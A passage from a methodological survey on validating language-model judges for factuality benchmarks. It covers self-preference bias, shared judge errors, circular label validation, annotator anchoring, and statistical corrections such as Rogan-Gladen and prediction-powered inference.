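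Clear reversals seem to be rarer in practice. Godbole and Jia report that GPT-4-Turbo disagreed with the human labels on 26% of pairs of models and Bespoke-MiniCheck on 20%, where disagreement means that one found a significant difference and the other did not. No judge reversed a difference that was significant in the human labels. This is reassuring about large gaps, but it is weak evidence about the close gaps that people argue about at the top of a leaderboard, because the datasets have too few claims per model to separate most pairs.

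Some calibration carries over to new models. Bespoke-MiniCheck gives each claim a score, so the researchers could adjust the threshold for flagging claims. They chose the threshold that matched the human error rate for one model, then applied it to five others on the same task. The average error in the estimated rates fell from 15.4 to 6.0 points for descriptions of businesses, and from 14.4 to 3.4 points for answers to questions. The largest error for any one model on the business descriptions was still 13 points. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy made the estimates worse than keeping the original threshold.

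### Judges and their own answers

A judge may also favor its own outputs. The original FACTS leaderboard for grounded responses used three judges, and Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than other models' outputs. The table shows what share of responses to the 860 public prompts each judge passed. The last two columns are averages of those shares.

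| Answering model | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | All three judges | Without its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2 | 76.0 | 83.6 | 83.3 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 | 72.7 | 87.7 | 82.9 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 71.7 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 83.0 |

Only the Claude judge ranks Claude first, and this is weak evidence of bias because the same judge ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro above Claude on the private prompts. Judges differ far more in strictness than in self-preference. On the same responses, Gemini's pass rate was about 15 points higher than GPT-4o's. An average self-preference like 3.23% also cannot separate bias from merit, because a model's own answers may be better.

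Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, get around this by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. For each answer, the researchers calculated

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own judge

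All eight judges favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. That is a large gap here, because the average ranks of the five models in the middle span only 1.25 places.

The bias ranged from 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. These figures do not measure partiality equally well for every judge. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5 about 2.0, so it could raise itself by only about one place, and it raised itself by 0.97.

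Hiding the models' names does not remove the bias. The judges showed it without seeing the names, and showing them the names reduced it slightly. Removing the scoring criteria left the bias at 1.26. The judges are presumably responding to style or habits of reasoning, which models from the same family may share. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say they cannot tell family preference from self-preference here, because the average includes each model's ranking of itself. But if models were neutral towards their siblings, and the average counts both judges equally, the family figure should be only about 0.6. Models therefore seem to favour their siblings nearly as much as themselves.

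The physicians' review is incomplete, so the study shows only that a model ranks its own answers differently than the other models do. Where the rankings differ, the model's own could be correct. The judges also ranked answers on overall clinical quality, which includes more than accuracy.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares automated judges with human preferences. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with answers from the same model or family, the judge favoured those answers by 5 to 11 percentage points. The effect was strongest for naturalness and overall quality, so it may be weaker when a judge only has to check a claim against a document.

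### What a panel of judges removes

The usual answer to self-preference is to average the scores of several judges from different companies. If one of three judges favours a model by 3.23 points and the others are neutral, the model still gains about 1.1 points, an advantage that companies without a judge on the panel don't get.

Even with a large panel, a close ranking may depend on whether a model's own judge is counted. Across all eight judges in the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, with mean ranks of 4.30 and 4.39. The reported figures imply that without each model's own judge, Sonnet would be ahead, at about 4.5 to Sol's 4.7.

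Excluding a model's own judge removes the direct bias, and excluding judges from the same family would address the family effect. This works for ranks, because every judge assigns the same eight ranks. With pass rates, it can make the comparison badly misleading, as the last column of the FACTS table shows. All three judges put GPT-4o last of the three models, but it comes first when each model's own judge is excluded, because it is the only model the strictest judge no longer scores. A benchmark that excludes judges must first correct for how strict each one is.

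Averaging across judges reduces the mistakes they make independently but not the ones they share, which is why the panel of nine judges was only about as informative as two independent votes. In tests by Tamber and colleagues on FaithBench, majority votes of three and four judges had balanced accuracies of 80.7% and 80.2%, below the 84.0% of o3-mini alone. Panels helped on some of their other datasets.

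### Errors that judges share

The PRIMEAPE benchmark can be used to compare judges with people and with each other. For each of its 2,205 pairs of responses, in seven languages, an annotator chose the better response or a tie on five criteria, including truthfulness. The five best of the twelve judges come from different companies, yet they agreed more with each other than with the annotators (an average kappa of 0.46, against 0.28). On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one. A vote of the five did slightly worse overall than the best judge alone (a macro F1 of 48.9, against 49.4), but slightly better on truthfulness.

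The judges may agree with each other more than with the human labels because they share errors, or because they are often right and the human labels are noisy. A simplified model shows that both explanations fit. Suppose there are only two labels, equally common. If two labellers are right with probabilities *a* and *b* and make independent mistakes, their kappa is (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1). The table gives two ways to arrive at the observed figures.

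| | Judges right | Human labels right | Kappa, two judges | Kappa, judge and human | Kappa, two humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy human labels, independent errors | 84% | 71% | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Perfect human labels, shared judge errors | 64% | 100% | 0.46 | 0.28 | 1 |

In the second row, judges with independent errors would have a kappa of only 0.08 with each other, so most of their agreement would have to come from shared mistakes. The two explanations predict very different results from a second annotator, but Mikhailov and colleagues can't test these predictions because a single annotator labelled each pair and someone else then reviewed the label.

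The limited evidence is mixed. In 57% of the unanimous "errors", the judges preferred one response where the annotator saw a tie, and the annotators seem to have used ties inconsistently. On naturalness, they called 95% of the French pairs a tie but only 13% of the Spanish ones, although the instructions were largely the same and the answers came from the same models. Differences between the responses could hardly explain that gap, so part of the disagreement between judges and annotators must reflect how people used the tie option.

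However, most of the twelve judges chose the longer response more often than people did, the kind of bias that would produce shared errors. Reading a judge's rationale doesn't help much to identify its errors, because wrong verdicts usually come with coherent rationales. In a separate check, people could tell which verdict the rationale supported in 87% of the cases where the judge was wrong.

Having a second person label the same items independently would largely settle whether disagreement comes from the judge or from noise in the human labels. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, the study of meeting summaries with an over-lenient judge, the two annotators had a kappa of 0.79 to 0.84 with each other, depending on the criterion. This was well above the judge's kappa with either of them on faithfulness. Random noise in the human labels can't explain that gap, since it would also have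 lowered the annotators' agreement with each other, so most of the remaining disagreement must come from the judge.

Two annotators can share a habit, such as calling everything a tie, and then their agreement proves less. Truthfulness labels can be tested more directly by checking the responses against sources. For example, one PRIMEAPE instruction asks for Chris Tucker's first film. One response named *House Party 3*, from 1994, and the other named a film from 1995. The annotator looked it up and chose the first. Researchers could have people check both responses against sources, without seeing the judges' or the annotator's verdict, for the comparisons where all five judges reject the human label and for a sample where the judges and annotator agree.

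## How the validation of a judge becomes circular

Validation is circular when the gold labels, or the choice of items, depend on the judge under test or on another judge that shares its errors. For example, if people know the judge's verdict when they check a disputed item, the verdict can influence the label that is supposed to test the judge. The judge is then scored partly on agreement with itself, which can inflate its measured accuracy even if it treats every answering model alike. Circularity is therefore a separate problem from self-preference.

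It can happen in at least six ways:

- Researchers tune the judge's prompt on the same items they use to report its accuracy, so the prompt may fit the quirks of those items.
- Annotators see the judge's verdict before they give their own, and some of them adopt it.
- Researchers recheck only the items on which the judge and the human label disagree. Mistakes that both made stay in the gold labels and count in the judge's favour.
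- The judge's verdict is one of the votes that decide the gold label.
- The judge helps to choose the items. If researchers drop the ones on which it contradicts itself, the remaining items are probably easier.
- The judge and the annotator rely on the same faulty source, such as an outdated reference answer, and make the same mistake without any contact.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) surveys research on how web pages get cited in AI search. Martinez considers the risk of circularity greatest when the same model rewrites the page, answers the question and scores the result. But a study can be circular even when a person has approved every label.

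### Rechecking only the disagreements

It is natural to have someone recheck only the items on which a judge and an older human label conflict. This saves a lot of work, but it raises the judge's score.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 claims, each either supported or unsupported. The judge and the old human labels are each correct on 900 of them. Both are wrong on the same 60 claims, and since there are only two possible labels, they agree on those 60. The judge alone is wrong on another 40, and the old labels alone are wrong on a different 40, so the two disagree on 80 claims. An expert who makes no mistakes settles those 80, and the researchers score the judge against the corrected labels.

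The judge now matches the gold label on the 860 claims that it and the old label both had right, and on the 40 where the expert overturned the old label. It also matches on the 60 claims that both had wrong, because nobody reviewed them. It therefore scores 96%, although its true accuracy is 90%.

If the judge's errors were independent of the errors in the old labels, both would be wrong on only about 10 claims (10% of 10%), and the same procedure would give a score of 91%.

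| | Many shared errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 860 | 810 |
| Only the judge wrong | 40 | 90 |
| Only the old label wrong | 40 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 10 |
| Judge's score on the old labels | 92% | 82% |
| Judge's score after perfect rechecking | 96% | 91% |
| Judge's true accuracy | 90% | 90% |

With two possible labels, the general rule is

score after perfect rechecking = true accuracy + share of claims that both get wrong

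The inflation comes entirely from the shared errors, so a more careful expert cannot reduce it. A less careful expert can increase it, because each time the expert wrongly accepts the judge's verdict, another wrong verdict counts as correct. If the expert always accepted the verdict, the judge would score 100%.

Rechecking moves the score much closer to the truth when errors are independent, from 82% to 91%, but further from it when many errors are shared, from 92% to 96%. Researchers can't tell which situation they are in unless they examine some of the agreements. High initial agreement doesn't distinguish the two, because shared errors also produce it.

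This can also rank a worse judge above a better one. A second judge that was right on 930 of the claims and made its mistakes independently of the old labels would share about 7 errors with them. After its own disagreements with the labels were settled, it would score 93.7%, below the 96% of the first judge, which is right on only 900.

Rechecking still improves the labels, raising the number of correct ones from 900 to 940 in the first case and to 990 in the second. It is therefore a good way to repair a benchmark, but the resulting score is a poor measure of the judge whose objections guided the repair. The check of SAFE's 100 disagreements with crowd workers has this weakness, and DeepFact-Eval's score on labels it helped to revise has a similar one.

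Medical researchers call the procedure discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect standard and retest only the patients on whom the two differ. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests when no perfect standard exists, reports that experts typically advise against the procedure because it produces biased estimates. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay*, a new test for a bacterium that causes pneumonia disagreed with the reference method on 3 of 58 specimens. After the laboratory retested those three with another method, the new test's sensitivity rose from 91% to 100% and its specificity from 96% to 100%. The new test may have been right each time, but the laboratory had no comparable check on the other 55 specimens.

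### Summaries relabelled with the models' reasons in view

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these practices. It tests whether wrong human labels make models look worse than they are at finding unsupported content in summaries, a grounded task. It uses two news summary datasets from the TRUE collection. In SummEval, which has 1,600 summaries, three experts rated consistency from 1 to 5, and a summary counts as consistent only if all three gave it a 5. In QAGS-C, which has 235 summaries, three annotators voted on each sentence, and a summary counts as inconsistent if any sentence failed the vote.

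GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each read the article and the summary, wrote a reason, and quoted the first unsupported words they found. If a model quoted anything, the researchers counted its verdict as "hallucinated". They marked a summary for adjudication unless both models and the original label agreed. There were 41 such conflicts in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval, of which the researchers adjudicated the first 100.

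The adjudicators were two of the researchers. They worked separately at first, but both saw the original label and each model's reason and quotation. Applying their own definitions of hallucination, they agreed on 87.8% of the QAGS-C conflicts and 83% of the SummEval ones, then discussed the rest. If they still disagreed, they took a majority of five votes, counting one each for the two adjudicators, the original label and the two models.

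In such a deadlock, the adjudicators' votes cancel out. If both models disagree with the original label, their label replaces it. If the models are split, the original label matches one of them and stands. The models can therefore overrule the label that is supposed to test them, but only in a few cases. At most 5 conflicts in QAGS-C and 17 of the 100 in SummEval could have reached such a deadlock.

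Finally, the researchers assumed that the original label was right wherever both models agreed with it. They extrapolated from the first 100 SummEval conflicts to the 142 that nobody adjudicated.

| | QAGS-C before | QAGS-C after | SummEval before | SummEval after (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini's accuracy | 85.96% | 90.21% | 88.66% | 91.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy | 87.66% | 96.17% | 86.89% | 90.69% |
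| Both models match the label | 82.55% | 88.93% | 84.75% | 92.37% |

On QAGS-C, GPT gained 4.25 points, or 10 summaries, and Gemini gained 8.51 points, or 20 summaries. The reported shares imply that the adjudicators overturned 22 of the 41 disputed labels in QAGS-C and 78 of the 100 in SummEval. Even if the models somewhat influenced the adjudicators, this is good evidence that the original labels contain errors. Some errors may come from SummEval's rule for combining ratings, under which a 4 from a single expert is enough to label a summary hallucinated. In 29 of the SummEval conflicts, both models found nothing wrong with a summary labelled hallucinated, and the adjudicators agreed with the models on 21 of them.

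The gains are much weaker evidence of how accurate the models are. In QAGS-C, nobody rechecked the 194 summaries on which both models and the original label agreed. If 10 of those labels (about 5%) are wrong, GPT's true accuracy is 85.96%, the same as the benchmark reported before the study. If 20 (about 10%) are wrong, Gemini's gain disappears too. The study has no data to rule out either error rate. Using two models does help, because only errors common to both models and the original label go unnoticed. An error that GPT shares with the label is still caught if Gemini's answer differs, and GPT lost credit for six QAGS-C summaries this way.

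The SummEval estimates are also inconsistent. According to the table, both models match the label on 92.37% of summaries but GPT matches it on only 91.00%, which is impossible because GPT matches the label whenever both models do. If the proportions from the first 100 conflicts held for the rest, GPT's accuracy would be about 94% and Gemini's about 97%, so the published gains may be smaller than the method would produce. The first 100 conflicts are also not a random sample.

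It is hard to tell how much the models' reasons swayed the adjudicators. They did not always side with the model, since they chose GPT's verdict in only 1 of the 12 QAGS-C conflicts that it alone caused. They did favour the verdict "hallucinated", which they chose in 34 of the 41 QAGS-C conflicts and 73 of the 100 in SummEval. When GPT alone caused a conflict, its verdict was usually "consistent", whereas Gemini's was usually "hallucinated", which may be why Gemini did better with the adjudicators. Only a verdict of "hallucinated" comes with a quotation that the adjudicator can find fault with. The adjudicators may have been finding real errors that the first annotators missed, or the quotations may have made them stricter. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasons and quotations can influence decisions. Separating the two effects would require a group that adjudicated the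 same summaries without seeing the models' reasons or quotations.

In Nahum and colleagues' study of four other TRUE datasets, annotators relabelled disputed examples without seeing either verdict. They found the original label wrong in 46% of disputes, compared with 54% and 78% here. The comparison is rough, since anchoring could explain the difference, but so could newer models or worse original labels.

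Experiments on other tasks confirm that a model's suggestions can greatly change annotators' labels. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found that average agreement between expert annotators' labels and a model's was 43.9% when the experts worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. Seeing a model's suggestions made them more confident but no faster. The model's F1 for some labels was up to 0.56 higher when it was scored against annotations it had influenced than against annotations from people who had worked unaided. Neither result proves that the assisted labels were worse, and people are easier to sway on a subjective label than on a claim they can check against a document. But labels that change this much under a model's influence cannot independently test that model.

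### Three validation studies compared

In *Refusing the Impossible*, the study of hallucinated code, a researcher labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then re-examined only the responses on which the two disagreed. The judge could not influence the first labels, but the reported 94% agreement is with the labels after re-examination. The researchers give no agreement figure for the first labels, so a reader can't tell how many changed. Eight disagreements remained, so the researcher did not defer to the judge every time.

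The same paper includes a smaller check without this weakness. A researcher labelled 30 hallucinated responses by the point at which the error would surface, such as when a program tries to install a package, and agreed with the judge on 29. The researchers do not mention rechecking these labels.

Two other details could make the main figure too high. The judge follows six decision rules that the researchers calibrated against human labels, and they do not report whether those labels came from the same 138 responses. The judge also receives a note explaining why each request is impossible, which makes its task easier, as a reference answer does, but can also bias its verdict. The researchers noticed that when a model used up its output limit and returned nothing, the judge often called the empty answer a refusal, apparently because the note said that refusing was right. They added a fixed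 rule for such cases, which affected 33 of 6,137 responses.

The notes can also be a shared source of error. A note may record that nobody has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite", but attackers sometimes register names that models invent. If someone later publishes a package under that name, a judge and a labeller who both trust the note will make the same mistake, even if neither sees the other's verdict. The researchers warn that such prompts depend on the state of the package registries at the time.

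A held-out sample shows whether tuning has made a judge look better than it is. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, had models write sentences from short structured facts, some true, some altered and some invented. A judge scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to its input. The researchers labelled 540 texts without seeing the judge's scores or the models' names, then used these labels to improve the prompt for a DeepSeek judge. Once the prompt was final, they labelled another 108 texts. They then gave the same prompt to other judges and measured agreement using a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in score more than small ones.

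| Judge | Tuning sample (540) | Held-out sample (108) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

DeepSeek's agreement fell sharply on the held-out texts, while the other judges' agreement barely changed or rose. The most likely explanation is that the prompt had come to fit DeepSeek's behaviour on the tuning sample. Harder texts alone can't explain the drop, because they should have lowered every judge's agreement. Chance may account for part of it, since 108 texts is a small sample.

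This design has its own weakness, because the researchers used DeepSeek's initial scores to balance both samples and get enough poor texts. A good text that DeepSeek had wrongly given a 1 was therefore more likely to be included than in a random draw. This may have lowered DeepSeek's agreement compared with the other judges', but it does not by itself explain the drop, since it affected both samples. Each text also has only one final label, which the researchers set after discussing unclear cases.

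The choice of judge affected the study's main finding. The study tested whether models are less faithful to facts that contradict what they learned in training. Altering the facts lowered faithfulness by 0.049 points on the five-point scale when Kimi was the judge, and by 0.177 points, more than three times as much, when DeepSeek was. On the tuning sample, DeepSeek's scores were within one point of the human scores for 80.9% of texts, which might have seemed good enough. Kochelka and colleagues conclude that a judge can agree well with humans overall and still have a bias that lines up with the effect under study.

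A sound validation on one task can also be weak evidence that a judge is accurate on another. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* used GPT-5-mini to label long answers to LongFact prompts after it agreed with human labels 95.3% of the time on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer. LongFact has no reference answers, and the judge had no search tool, so it relied entirely on what it had learned in training. The paper states that the 95.3% agreement does not establish the accuracy of the LongFact labels.

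The judge also influenced which TruthfulQA answers counted. The researchers started with 2,000 answers, had the judge recheck from its own knowledge every answer it had marked as hallucinated, and dropped the 147 on which it changed its mind. On the remaining 1,853, its verdicts matched human labels 95.3% of the time. Its first verdicts on all 2,000 would have been right 88.3% of the time if people had labelled all 147 dropped answers correct, and 95.7% if they had labelled them all incorrect. Since the researchers drop such answers in the real data too, 95.3% is a fair estimate for the labels they keep on tasks of this kind. But the remaining answers are probably easier to judge. For SQuAD, another set of questions, the recheck removed 18% to 25% of the answers.

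For LongFact, it removed only 1.4% to 6.6%. The researchers attribute this low rate to both passes relying on the same knowledge. If the model has learned something false, it will probably make the same mistake twice. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that the labels are reliable.

The LongFact labels give another reason to doubt the judge. For the largest answering model, it marked 14.8% of the training answers as hallucinated when they were limited to 256 tokens (word fragments), but only 3.6% when the limit was 1,024. Longer answers make more claims, so they have more chances to be wrong. The prompt also changed with the limit, so the longer answers may have kept to safer facts, but the judge may equally have missed errors in them. Only labels from a person or a judge with access to sources could settle this.

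### Keeping the benefit of the judge's evidence

Hiding the judge's evidence from annotators would be the simplest way to avoid influencing them, but they would then miss errors that the judge could have pointed out. In Huang and colleagues' first audit round, specialists who read an agent's evidence corrected most of the errors it had caught. People who merely deferred to the agent would also have adopted its mistakes, but the specialists rarely did, which is the best reply to the worry about anchoring. Annotators can also easily test a judge's argument about a document, for example by checking whether the article really gives a different date.

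The benefit comes from the evidence, and the circularity comes from the order in which people see things and from which items they recheck. Researchers can therefore keep one and avoid most of the other:

1. Draw the validation items at random from the answers the judge will label. Set some aside before anyone writes or improves the judge's prompt.
2. Have people label the items without seeing the judge's verdicts, and keep these blind labels permanently.
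3. Send every disagreement to adjudicators, mixed with a random share of the agreements.
4. Show the adjudicators the evidence for each verdict in random order, without revealing which came from a person and which from the judge.
5. Score the judge on the items set aside, and publish its agreement with both the blind labels and the adjudicated ones.

The expert can estimate the shared errors by checking a random sample of the agreements. In the example with 1,000 claims, the judge and the old labels agree on 920, of which 60 are wrong. If the expert checks one in ten of these, or 92 claims, about 6 will have wrong labels. Each stands for ten, so the estimate is 60 shared errors, or 6% of all claims. Subtracting this from the inflated 96% gives the true accuracy of 90%. The expert would have to check 172 claims instead of 80, still far fewer than 1,000. The estimate is rough, because a sample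 of 92 could easily contain 3 or 9 wrong labels, which would give an accuracy of 93% or 87%.

Mixing in agreements also prevents adjudicators from guessing that somebody objected to every item they see. But an agreement comes with evidence for only one verdict, so adjudicators would recognize it. To avoid this, researchers could have a model write the best case for the opposite verdict, or have adjudicators label every item from the source before they read any arguments.

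Hiding the source of each verdict from reviewers is practical. Huang and colleagues did it for a few disputed SciFact labels, and the reviewers sided with the agent no more often than with the dataset. In the SummEval study, by contrast, the adjudicators knew which verdicts came from models and usually sided with the models when both opposed the label. The two studies' material differs too much for this contrast to prove anything about anchoring, but the SciFact result shows that reviewers don't always favor the judge when they compare arguments without knowing their source.

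Publishing both scores lets readers see how much adjudication changed the result. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infections in joint fluid, similarly reports what an investigation of discordant specimens found, but does not use those findings to recalculate the test's performance.

A researcher who cannot do all this can still check a random sample. For *FACTUM*, two assessors independently labelled 100 randomly drawn verdicts from the judge, 50 for each of two answering models. Because the draw was random, shared mistakes were as likely to be checked as any other verdict. Kappa with the judge was 0.64 for one model and 0.71 for the other. These figures are lower than the 0.91 in *Refusing the Impossible*, but the tasks are different, and the *FACTUM* figures do not depend on re-examining only the disagreements.

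None of these steps removes errors that come from a shared source. If the reference answer is out of date, adjudicators and blind annotators who rely on it will make the same mistake as the judge. At least some items need to be checked against evidence the judge did not use, such as a fresh search or the package registry.

Items with planted errors have labels that do not depend on any judge, but they can still be a poor test of one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) examines labels that researchers assign according to how an item was made, for example by marking every answer from a certain prompt as false. Such labels can all be correct and still be useless for validation if the false answers also look different on the surface, because a judge could then score well without checking any facts. Researchers can test for this by running a crude program that uses only features such as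 length and wording. If the program scores as well as the judge, the judge's high score is not evidence that the judge can check facts.

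## What a small manual sample can establish

If people correctly label every claim in a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, and each claim has only one right label, then the validation is not circular, and sample size is the main limit on what it can prove.

If a judge agrees with 90 of 100 labels, the 95% interval for its true agreement runs from about 83% to 94%. Agreement on 180 of 200 gives 85% to 93%, and 360 of 400 gives 87% to 93%. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many labels. Even agreement on 100 of 100 is compatible with an error rate of nearly 4%, which matters if the models being ranked differ by two or three points.

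### Agreement when few claims are unsupported

A precise estimate of agreement can still mislead when errors are rare. For example, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity might check 10,000 claims, of which 5% are unsupported.

| | Judge: unsupported | Judge: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truth: unsupported** | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| **Truth: supported** | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
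| **Total** | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

The judge labels 9,425 claims correctly, or 94.25%. A program that labels every claim "supported" is correct on 95% but finds no errors. The program scores higher because only 400 of the judge's 875 flags (46%) are correct. The program misses the 400 errors that the judge catches but avoids its 475 false alarms. Any judge is less accurate than this program when fewer than half of its flags are correct.

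Kappa does distinguish the judge from the program, at 0.55 for the judge and 0 for the program. But a small sample contains too few unsupported claims to measure the judge's sensitivity precisely. A random sample of 100 claims will include about five unsupported ones, so nearly all the labelling effort goes into supported claims. If the judge catches four of the five, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 38% to 96%. If it catches eight of ten in a sample of 200, the interval runs from 49% to 94%.

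Agreement figures from different benchmarks are therefore also hard to compare. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026), which tests data analysis rather than factuality, used a judge to compare models' answers with reference answers. In a blind human audit, people agreed with the judge on 93.11% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.8623. These figures imply a chance agreement of 50%, so people, the judge or both must have accepted about half of the answers. The judge in the table has slightly higher agreement but a much lower kappa, because unsupported claims are so rare there that chance agreement is 87%.

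### Correcting the measured error rate

The same judge flags 8.75% of claims when only 5% are unsupported. If its sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate, *π*. The share flagged, as before, is *π* × sensitivity + (1 − *π*) × (1 − specificity), and solving for *π* gives

*π* = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 0.05. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reporting it in place of the judge's raw score. They point out that the same judge can overestimate or underestimate the error rate, depending on how common errors are. This judge's raw score is 8.75% when the true rate is 5%, 20% when it is 20%, and 35% when it is 40%.

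The judge's sensitivity and specificity are estimated from the labelled sample, so errors in them carry over into the estimated share of unsupported claims. When 5% of claims are unsupported, errors in specificity matter far more than errors in sensitivity. A flag rate of 8.75% implies that 2.4% of claims are unsupported if the judge's true specificity is 93%, and 7.5% if it is 97%. Changing the sensitivity from 80% to 70% or 90% moves the estimate only to 5.8% or 4.4%.

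The variance of the corrected rate combines all the sources of uncertainty. If the judge has labelled *N* claims, and the human sample contains *m*ᵤ unsupported and *m*ₛ supported ones, it is approximately

[ flagged × (1 − flagged) / *N* + *π*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / *m*ᵤ + (1 − *π*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / *m*ₛ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Labelling more claims with the judge shrinks only the first term. With 200 human labels, 10 of them "unsupported", and an unlimited number of judged claims, the estimated unsupported rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of about 4.3 points either way (0.7% to 9.3%). Counting the unsupported claims among the same 200 gives a margin of 3.0 points, so the estimate is more precise without the judge.

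Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when the corrected judge beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge never helps unless both exceed about 85%. At 90%, it helps when between 17% and 83% of answers are wrong, and at 95%, when between 6% and 94% are. The researchers tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. Factuality judges with reference answers are often more accurate than judges of preference, but a good model makes few unsupported claims, and the corrected judge helps least when errors are rare.

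In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels, the corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the usual interval around the raw score almost never did. On Chatbot Arena, however, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models with similar win rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

The correction performs poorly here because it wastes information. A random sample of 200 claims shows directly how many are unsupported, but the formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference uses the labels more fully. It starts from the judge's average over all the unlabelled claims, then adds the mean difference between the human and the judge on the labelled ones:

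estimate = judge's flag rate on unlabelled claims + (human rate − judge's flag rate) on labelled claims

Suppose the judge flags 8.75% of the unlabelled claims. Among 200 labelled claims, people find 10 unsupported (5%) and the judge flags 18 (9%). The estimated share of unsupported claims is 8.75% + (5% − 9%) = 4.75%. This calculation doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and the estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the same bias affects both of the judge's rates and cancels out.

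It can still be noisier than the human labels, and for this judge it is, with a margin of 3.3 points. The remedy is to give the judge less weight:

estimate = human rate on labelled claims + *λ* × (judge's flag rate on unlabelled claims − its flag rate on labelled claims)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the previous formula. With many unlabelled claims, the best weight is the covariance of the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels, or 0.45 here. The estimate becomes 5% + 0.45 × (8.75% − 9%) = 4.9%. It falls slightly because the judge flagged a slightly larger share of claims in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests that unsupported claims were slightly overrepresented in the sample.

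With this weight and many unlabelled claims, using the judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1 / (1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the human and judge labels. For this judge *ρ*² is 0.335 and the factor is 1.5, so 200 human labels give about the same precision as 300 would without the judge. The table compares the methods at a true rate of 5%, assuming that the judge has labelled an unlimited number of claims.

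| Method, with 200 human labels | 95% margin (points) | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.0 | 200 |
| Correction from sensitivity and specificity | ±4.3 | about 100 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | ±3.3 | about 170 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±2.5 | about 300 |

Running the judge on more claims soon stops improving the estimate. With 2,000 unlabelled claims, the 200 human labels already give as precise an estimate as 287 would without the judge. To estimate the rate to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 1,800 claims without the judge and about 1,200 with it.

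*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares such methods on human preferences between pairs of models, using a random 10% of the data for calibration. The weighted version and two related estimators gave intervals roughly three times narrower than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Intervals from uncorrected scores nearly always contained the true win rate when the judge's two kinds of error happened to cancel, but never did in several cases where the judge was badly biased.

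### Labels from another model's answers

The older correction, based on sensitivity and specificity, has an advantage when researchers want to reuse labels. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled claims are a random sample of the claims being scored. Suppose instead that they come from an older model, 20% of whose claims are unsupported. The judge also flags 20% of those claims, because its false positives and false negatives cancel at that rate, so the human-minus-judge difference is zero. For a new model with 5% unsupported claims, the full-weight estimate would then be the judge's uncorrected rate of 8.75%, while the older correction would still give 5%.

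Lee, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. They fixed the test accuracy at 50%, varied the accuracy in the calibration data from 25% to 75%, and found that only the Rogan–Gladen correction, out of five estimators, stayed unbiased. But they assumed that the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both datasets. That assumption is doubtful, because Godbole and Jia found that judges' error rates depend on an answer's wording and on the model that wrote it. If the new model's errors are subtler and the judge catches only 60% of them, it flags 7.75% of claims and the corrected estimate is 3.7%, which would make the new model look better than it is.

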